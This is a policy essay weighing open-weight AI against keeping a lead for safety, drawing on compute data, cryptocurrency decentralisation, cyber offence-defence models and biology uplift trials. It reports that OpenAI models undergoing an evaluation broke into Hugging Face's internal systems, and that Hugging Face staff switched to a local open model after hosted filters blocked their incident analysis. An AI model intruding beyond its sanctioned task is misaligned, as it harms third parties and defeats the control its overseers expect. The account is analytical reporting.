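Suppose a careful company is 12 months ahead of its nearest careless rival when another developer publishes the weights of a model five months behind the careful company's. The rival can download that model and build on it, which cuts the careful company's lead to about five months. If the company needed eight months to make its AI safe, Plan C has failed, even if the company did nothing wrong.

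A real rival would need some time to learn to use the new model and enough compute to train a successor. (The next section covers how far open models actually lag.) The leader can also shorten its own lead by selling access to its best model, since customers can distil it. Plan C therefore pushes companies to keep their strongest models secret even from paying users. This secrecy makes a coup easier, and the same months of lead that allow safety work also allow a seizure of power.

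A recent case shows how a lead might help with security as well as alignment. In early December 2026, after advances in code-breaking, American security agencies and large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear when Mowshowitz wrote about it. If a closed model finds such a weakness first, its developer can warn the banks before thieves learn of it. Early access to a bug finder would give the same head start.

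Buterin could reply that the developer would also decide which banks to warn, and might overlook those in poorer countries. That is a serious objection, but the developer can fix it with a better list of people to warn, without publishing the weights.

Developers could partly resolve the conflict by publishing small models that run on a phone, or large ones that are well over a year old. These wouldn't help a careless company much at the frontier, so people would gain private, dependable AI and the leader would keep most of its lead. This would satisfy someone who mainly wants useful tools outside any company's control, but not someone who wants nobody to have a decisive advantage, because the leader would still have one.

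### Which premises can anyone test?

Alexander and Buterin rely on different facts, and evidence could settle some of them sooner than others.

| Premise | Who needs it | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one | Alexander | Outside evaluators comparing the companies' models and safety records |
| The leader will stop and spend its lead on safety | Alexander | Its past choices when safety was expensive |
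| A few months of concentrated work can align a superintelligence | Alexander | Trials with current models, though success might not carry over |
| Defences can spread before dangerous AI does | Buterin | The speed at which people install patches, filters and vaccines |
| Nobody can use a downloaded model to do irreparable harm | Buterin, if he wants the strongest models open | Tests of what people can do with such models before their release |

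There is already some evidence about whether a careful leader would give up some of its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as claiming that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that by racing, Anthropic encourages others to race, and that it could set an example of good practice just as well from second place.

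Even if Amodei's examples are all accurate, they concern a commercial lead that a company can hope to win back. Plan C requires a far bigger sacrifice, when the leader may think that stopping would let somebody worse control the future. Before that moment comes, a company could make its promise more credible by giving outsiders the power to halt its training. If it refused while its lead was small, there would be little reason to expect it to agree once the lead was decisive.

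## What do open weights hand over, and what stays concentrated?

Alexander fears open weights and Buterin welcomes them, but both assume that publishing a model takes power away from frontier companies. It takes away some, because anyone who downloads the model gets everything she needs to use it, but she gets very little of what she would need to build a better one.

### What comes with a download

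Suppose a hospital wants AI to summarise patients' notes. If it downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the notes never leave the building, and its engineers can train the model further on summaries the doctors liked. The model stays the same until the hospital changes it, so last year's test results still apply. If the developer goes bankrupt, or falls out with the government of the hospital's country, the hospital loses only future versions.

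Open models also help people who never download one, because a supplier can demand less from customers who have an alternative. If a good open model exists, a hospital that loses its OpenAI account can switch to it and be a few months behind in quality instead of losing AI altogether, so OpenAI has less leverage over the hospital.

The hospital usually gets neither the training data nor the compute it would need to train a successor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, would take about 460 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would take 17 days.

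The developer also still decides whether to publish the next model, and people who built on earlier releases have no right to it. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has released many of its Qwen models for download, but according to Epoch, it offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a hosted service. Meta does the same with its strongest models.

### Which models fit on a home computer?

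The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding parameters to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but usually makes the model slightly worse.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 16 | 60 GB | One data-centre chip |
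| 30 billion parameters | 4 | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| Mistral Large 4 (1.05 trillion parameters) | 8 | 1,050 GB | Eight chips of 141 GB, or four of 288 GB |

The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 30-billion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer, and the text of a long conversation. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, needs a server. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves only 78 for all its users' conversations once the model is loaded.

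Data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a server like this costs a few hundred thousand. Few households could buy one, but a university, a town or a cooperative could. If 500 people shared a $300,000 server, each would pay $600, plus a share of the electricity and maintenance.

Most people would rent access to an open model from a cloud company rather than run it themselves, and that company could read their requests or close their accounts. But several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one can switch to another without changing models. Customers of a closed model have fewer hosts to choose from, because the developer decides who may host it.

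### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag had been around three months in October 2025. The difference between the two lags is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

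Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2. These scores are uncertain (Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159), so the average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

An open model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable, if the closed models have just made a big jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

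The lag also varies by task. Open models trailed by about seven months, more than the average, on Epoch's test of whether AI can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. They also trail by more than the average in hacking. Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to tests that everyone can see.

People with ordinary hardware are further behind the frontier than people with servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A model that performs as well as a year-old frontier model can still be very useful.

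Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the newer models are plainly good enough for many jobs.

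So the hospital probably doesn't need a frontier model. At the current lag, a careful company following Plan C would be only about four months ahead of a careless rival that downloads the best open model.

### Chinese laboratories make most of the best ones

In August 2026, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported that Chinese developers had made four of the five top-performing open-weight models (BOFIT, 2026). Siemens and several other European firms were experimenting with Chinese models in their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in July, Chinese companies had made the five most popular models, and six of the top ten, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models.

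OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so its data probably overstate how widely people use Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Their revenue is lower partly because people can use an open model without paying its developer. That is good for users but makes it less certain that the developer can afford to keep releasing models.

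A developer also influences what its model will discuss. Chinese models often avoid subjects that Beijing censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss them and published the result. If R1 had been closed, nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this. But Perplexity had to know what to look for, and a subtler bias could easily survive this kind of retraining.

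### Who owns the compute?

Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Shares by country depend on what the researchers count:

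| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for the five largest firms | Just over 5% |
| "Frontier AI compute", 2025–26 (MUFG) | About 75% | 15% |

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent. Epoch's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's compute, according to Epoch's median estimate, which is very uncertain. But on any of these measures, China, which makes most of the best open models, has far less compute than the United States.

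Companies can also use compute without owning it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of this compute. Anthropic rents some of its compute from Google, a competitor. Epoch AI adds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. So a new developer with enough money can rent what it needs, as long as the owners find it more profitable to supply a rival than to shut it out.

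The problem is the amount of money involved. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. This spending may be hard to sustain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, while Microsoft still had cash left over.

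Newly sold computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch. If a university buys the same amount of compute every quarter, its share of the new supply therefore halves in nine months.

Developers behind the frontier have done surprisingly well with less compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later. Better algorithms help every follower, and distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, may have helped too. If distillation matters a great deal, open developers still depend on the companies they are catching up with.

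### Was the *Nature* paper right?

In the best-known sceptical account, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that people have wrongly applied their hopes for open-source software to AI. A programmer with a laptop can improve a free text editor and publish the result. Someone with a model's weights can adapt the model, but a few large companies still own the data centres and the best data, and pay the many workers who label it.

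Widder and colleagues also point out that large companies gain from openness. Most researchers build models with PyTorch, software that began at Meta. Meta can use the improvements outsiders make to PyTorch and hire people who already know it. A very large company that calls its models "open" can also ask legislators for lighter rules on behalf of small developers. Widder and colleagues accept that open models allow some oversight and experiments, but conclude that openness alone does not make power less concentrated.

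The paper has held up well on compute, since the five biggest owners have an even larger share than they did in early 2024. It has held up less well on who can make a good model, since Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek now publish models that compete with those of much richer American firms, despite owning no global cloud business. They can study each other's published methods and weights, which probably helps them all keep up. Openness seems to have made the market for models more competitive without making the market for compute any less concentrated.

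Widder and colleagues are right that open weights are no substitute for spreading production, but open weights are still worth having because they make people who use AI less dependent on any one provider. Similarly, a right to leave an employer makes workers much less dependent on any one company, even though it does not break up large companies.

### Nvidia buys the main download site

Most people find open models through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027.

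Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. In *It's Official*, Lilly (2026) quotes him as having called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". Nvidia says Delangue proposed the sale himself. It has promised that the site will stay open to every developer and not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia could keep that promise and still favour itself. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that models on the site might run fastest on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could also decide which models appear at the top of search results. But it sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, so it has a good commercial reason to keep open models popular.

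The sale matters less than a comparable purchase of a closed developer would. Nvidia can't delete a model that a hospital's engineers downloaded last year, and anyone can put a copy on another site if the model's licence allows it. Alibaba already runs a rival site, ModelScope. But most users go where the models and the other users are, so the owner of the main site will influence which models people try next.

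### Individuals, firms or states?

So far, open weights have moved power mostly to other companies. The largest open models need a server, and a business can use one enough to justify the cost. Cloud companies can earn money from models they didn't train. Start-ups can build products without OpenAI's permission, and Siemens can bargain with an American supplier because it has a Chinese alternative.

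Open weights have shifted some power to other states. Brazil or Finland could run a good model for its civil service on domestic servers, and no foreign company could switch it off. China has gained influence as the main supplier of the best open models, although it can't take back those it has already released. The United States still has most of the compute and could give a new model to its own agencies months before anyone else had one as good. Its allies control much of the equipment for making more chips.

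Open weights give individuals privacy and a model that nobody can take away, which is especially valuable to journalists and dissidents who can't trust a hosted service. People who run a model on their own graphics card also depend less on one supplier. But they have no more say than before over what the frontier laboratories build, and they remain subject to the same authorities, including a government that can arrest them.

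### Bitcoin's miners

Bitcoin is an earlier test of whether a technology that anyone may use remains widely distributed. Its software has been free since 2009. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments to the ledger by guessing numbers until one fits, and the winner receives bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning is its share of all the guesses. At first people mined on home computers, but by 2013 specialised chips were taking over, and mining moved to wherever electricity was cheap.

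Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, or some 52,560 a year, so a miner with a ten-millionth of the network's computing power would wait 190 years, on average, to win one. Small miners therefore join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the winnings. The pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block.

Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018) found in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* that four miners or pools had more than 53 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power on average, and three had 61 per cent of Ethereum's. Makarov and Schoar (2021) examined the individual miners within pools in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* and estimated that about 50 miners controlled close to half of Bitcoin's capacity.

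These shares are alarming, but members can leave a pool quickly, which limits its power. When the pool GHash.io briefly passed half of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014, some miners left and the operator promised to stay below 40 per cent. A pool with more than half could reverse its own recent payments or block other people's, but it could not take their coins, because users' computers check every block and reject any that breaks the rules.

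Bitcoin users also kept a say in the rules, even after mining had become concentrated. In 2017, during the dispute over block size, companies and pools with over 80 per cent of the mining power agreed to double the limit. They gave up that November because too many users opposed the change.

We have less reason to expect the same of AI companies, because AI models are harder to verify than Bitcoin blocks. A home computer can check a block in seconds, but nobody can yet inspect a model with a trillion parameters and confirm that it has no hidden loyalty to its developer.

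### Ethereum's block builders

Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022. The network now chooses who proposes each block at random from people who have put down a deposit. Buterin and other developers hoped this would let ordinary people take part, and it greatly reduced electricity use. But the order of trades within a block can be worth a lot of money, and finding the best order takes expertise. Most proposers therefore auction the job to specialist builders, who bid to have their finished blocks used. Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*, found that two builders were producing more than 85 per cent of blocks.

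American sanctions showed how much this sort of concentration matters. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned dealings with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from, and many firms that handle blocks began leaving out its transactions. At the peak that November, about 79 per cent of new blocks complied with the sanctions, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. If everyone else accepted the banned transactions, a user would have waited about five blocks on average, or about one minute at twelve seconds a block.

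A small minority was therefore enough to keep the service available. That helps protect against censorship, but it also suggests that a dangerous use of AI would be hard to stop, because a single willing supplier may be enough to sustain it.

### The DAO theft

The clearest case of a leaderless network enforcing a decision came in 2016. That April a group of programmers launched The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and had no managers. Investors put in about 12 million ether, which was worth around $150 million and was roughly a seventh of all ether at the time.

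1. **The theft.** On 17 June an attacker found that the program paid out money before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker's own program kept asking for another payment before the balance changed, and moved about 3.6 million ether into a copy of the fund. The DAO's rules then held the money there for about four weeks.
2. **A failed freeze.** The same day, Buterin proposed that miners refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Developers wrote the software and many miners supported it. On 28 June, researchers pointed out that an attacker could exploit the new rule to swamp the network at no cost, so the developers abandoned it.
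3. **A rescue.** Meanwhile, volunteers used the original bug to drain most of the remaining ether before other thieves could.
4. **A vote.** Developers prepared a "hard fork", a change to the rules that would move all the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a program from which investors could withdraw it. In an informal vote weighted by wealth, 87 per cent were in favour, but the voters held only about 5.5 per cent of all ether.
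5. **The fork.** On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new rule took effect. Most miners had installed the new software, and investors could collect their money.
6. **The dissenters.** Some people refused to change the ledger after the fact and kept the old one running. It survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins.

Within 33 days, a network with no formal ruler made a collective decision and enforced it on somebody who objected. This shows that decentralised groups can act together, and it is some evidence against Buterin's own view that such groups are bad at punishing people.

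But power in the network was still somewhat concentrated. Buterin had great influence, a few developers wrote the change, and a handful of pools did most of the mining. This probably made it easier to decide quickly. The decision had little democratic basis, since the people who voted for it together owned less than 5 per cent of all ether. Dissenters could at least leave with their coins, which most governments don't allow.

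The method would work badly against someone who misuses a downloaded AI model. Ether is valuable only because other people accept it, so the majority could take away the thief's gains by agreeing on a different ledger. A model keeps working regardless of what other people agree on. If a million people deleted their copies of a dangerous model, one person who kept hers could still use it to design a virus. The DAO's investors also had four weeks to act while the money sat still, and they got it back, but nobody can reverse an epidemic that way.

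## Can defenders keep up if attackers have the same models?

Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, a world with strong open-weight models has to rely heavily on defence. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win because they will have more compute, while Buterin expects them to win if enough people install things like air filters and verified software. Both could be right about computers but wrong about biological viruses, because a hacked company can usually repair the damage and try again, whereas deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed.

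### When better tools help the attacker

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) defines the offence-defence balance in the usual way, as the relative ease of attacking and defending. Political scientists often write it as a ratio. If a country has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, noted that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border achieves little because an attacker can go around it, but spending twice as much closes the gap. Germany exploited this kind of gap in 1940 when it invaded France, whose fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

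They found a similar pattern in computer security. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine usable ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe tried more realistic assumptions and found the same basic pattern.

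This supports the decentralist case, at least in the long run, and the case is stronger if both sides use the same model. The formula assumes that the two searches are unrelated, but two copies of one model will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender. If the overlap were complete, a defender who searched first would leave the attacker no new flaws to find.

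However, the formula also treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that the result assumes companies will invest in defence. Many don't, and an emergency in autumn 2026 showed how much this matters.

### A flaw in most of the web

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability on "ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. One range imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. With a fixed budget for each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged almost ten. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

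Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies more to small, neglected networks than to a well-guarded bank. But there are a great many such networks, and AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

The emergency concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help turn two flaws into a working attack called PHP2Shell.

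Accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery, while a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says a human decided where to look. A bug that looked harmless in 2024 had become critical by 2026. Defenders who fix only the flaws that today's attackers can use will keep having this problem as models improve.

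The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, planned to release the fix in coordination with other companies. Details leaked two days early, so the foundation had to rush out the fix on 21 October. According to ITPro, attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites within hours. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that the foundation no longer supported. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

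If owners install only a share q of the fixes for the flaws that defenders find, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the attacker's usable flaws on a typical machine becomes A × (1 − qD/N). The table again assumes 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. Its last column sets q to 27 per cent, the share of PHP installations that were running supported versions.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install every fix | If they install 80% | If they install 27% |
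|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 43 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 73 |

If owners install fewer than half the fixes, better tools keep helping the attacker until both sides know every flaw. The last column is somewhat too pessimistic about PHP, because some suppliers adapted the fix for older versions. But low installation rates are common. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices, and that the median fix took 32 days.

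Even so, three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins from millions of attempted attacks. The attack was hard to carry out on a real website, partly because the attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP. Some owners also took their sites offline while they worked on them, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian cyber agency, whose site carried the official advice on what to do.

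The news got worse when Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reported that attackers had been using PHP2Shell against Check Point security equipment since 30 October, sometimes installing destructive tools. Seven of the 18 new flaws in the headline were critical, and a security firm had used AI to find at least one of them.

On the whole, defenders coped, partly because the attack was awkward to carry out. They can't count on that next time, since a better model might do the awkward parts for the attacker. It also helped that they could switch a website off, repair it and switch it on again.

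In Meta's August letter, Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find and fix their flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recounts a similar, earlier argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who thought that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and that publicity prompts programmers to repair them. PHP is open source and extremely widely used, but these flaws remained in it for more than a decade, and publicity among a few overworked maintainers did not get them repaired. Somebody still has to pay people to make repairs, even when the code is open.

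Officials and policy researchers also expect attackers to benefit sooner. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would improve defence over time but was already making threats faster and larger. IAPS's *After Mythos* predicts that defenders will adapt more slowly than attackers without continued government support. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business that uses software strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. This is good advice, but a small hospital will struggle to follow it.

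### What Hugging Face used an open model for

Zuckerberg writes in his letter that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, have relied on widely available open models "to patch vulnerabilities". A swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) began a joint response with Hugging Face.

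Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an open model to work out what the agents had touched, based on a log of more than 17,000 events they had left behind. Its staff first sent the material to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them finish in hours work that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on the company's machines.

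Zuckerberg is right that an open model was useful, but wrong about what it did. Hugging Face reports closing the holes the intruders had used, but doesn't say that any model wrote the repairs. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) likewise describes GLM-5.2 analysing the attack. The difference matters a little, because a model some months behind the frontier can more easily investigate a break-in than race an attacker to find new flaws.

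The case is still a good argument for open weights, because the filters restricted the victim without stopping the attacker. Closed developers could reduce the problem by verifying defenders' identities in advance and giving them a less restricted model, but a small firm may not think to apply until after a break-in. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

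The breach also counts against relying on secrecy, because OpenAI had kept its weights private and its models still attacked another company. But Hugging Face's staff removed the intruders only after they had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The staff then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Recovering after an attack is acceptable if the worst result is stolen data, but it may not be enough if the attack could do more serious harm.

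### Using the months before a capability spreads

In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggests using the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare for it. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". She observes that the first developer to reach a new capability usually needs an enormous amount of compute, but others can then reach it more cheaply each year, so keeping it from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls.

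Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a downloadable model with similar hacking ability would have arrived between August and November. The PHP flaws were still there in October, and the maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years.

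A six-month buffer is long enough to fix a known flaw in a supported program, but it is probably too short to replace the old software on most of the world's websites, and far too short to upgrade the world's encryption. American and British officials hope to complete that upgrade by the start of 2031, according to *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, an Associated Press story in Arab News.

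In December 2026, the US called for better encryption after AI companies told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency) and two other federal cyber offices judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

In the statement, the agencies don't explicitly promise that defenders will hear about such discoveries first. They write that they are bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure providers to prepare systems for the "inevitable widespread use" of these capabilities, including by criminals. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* adds that this work includes giving infrastructure providers the information they need, but that the statement sets no timetable and doesn't name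 the affected systems.

Some defenders heard about the discovery early. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said it had been briefed on "something" and that he could not yet give all the details. Cloudflare was one of eight companies, all American, that publicly backed the government's advice. Briefing some companies first is a sensible way to handle a dangerous discovery, but it means a bank in Nairobi has to upgrade its encryption without knowing what Cloudflare knows.

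Early warning can't protect everything. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Upgrading the encryption won't protect medical records that somebody has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the further possibility that thieves could steal a new code-breaking method from the laboratory that discovered it, which would eliminate the buffer.

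### One user in ten million

Civilisation can survive stolen records, but Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if a widely available technology could do much worse damage. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to care, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

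His main example is "easy nukes". Luckily, the physics of atomic bombs means that building one takes rare material and a large industrial effort. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, some glass and a battery, cities would not last long, because a few people would do it even though most never would.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes or work together to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would welcome destruction. His remedy involves much stronger policing and global governance, which is roughly what decentralists hope to avoid.

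The number of users matters because more users means more potential attackers, each with some chance of success. Suppose a billion people have a superintelligent agent that would help with anything, and one in ten million of them wants to kill as many people as possible. That makes 100 would-be mass killers. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, defences would have to cut each would-be killer's annual chance of success to about one in 10,000.

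Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument depends on people being afraid of losing to one another. It is a good argument about companies, lawsuits and ordinary crime, but it doesn't help much against attackers who are willing to die, because they have nothing to fear from other people, however many are well armed. Defenders can only protect themselves from such attackers, and they have to succeed every time.

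The figures are invented, and there are good reasons to think that the real risk is lower. Someone who wants to kill millions may be too disorganised to finish a long project, with or without help. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Someone who gets advice from an agent also still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives others chances to stop him.

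The hypothesis is therefore conditional. If some technology lets one person destroy a city, and no defence can stop it, then giving everyone access is fatal. Its relevance to open weights depends on whether AI makes biology such a technology, and there is some direct evidence on that.

### Can a model teach a beginner laboratory biology?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use the strongest AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

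Only four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) and five in the group without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. This result is much more informative than a written test score, since a model can do very well on questions about laboratory work without being able to help a beginner whose cells keep dying.

AI may still have helped. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled a beginner's chance of success. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically clear.

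The trial is even weaker evidence about models released since. By the end of 2026, the models it tested were well over a year old. Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 have since caught up with GPT-5, so people can download models that are probably more capable than those in the trial. A newer model might be better at spotting a beginner's mistake from a photograph or at planning weeks of work. The participants were also beginners, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who needs less help and could do more with it.

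Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory isn't very reassuring about pathogens either. They left such attacks for future work, and their result depends on two conditions that are doubtful in biology: a defender who fully covers a point of attack must be nearly safe there, and enough investment must eventually cover every point. Vaccines often fail to prevent infection, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw completely. Making a vaccine for every possible virus also looks hopeless. Buterin's preference for air filtering therefore makes sense, because a filter works against airborne viruses that nobody has thought of yet.

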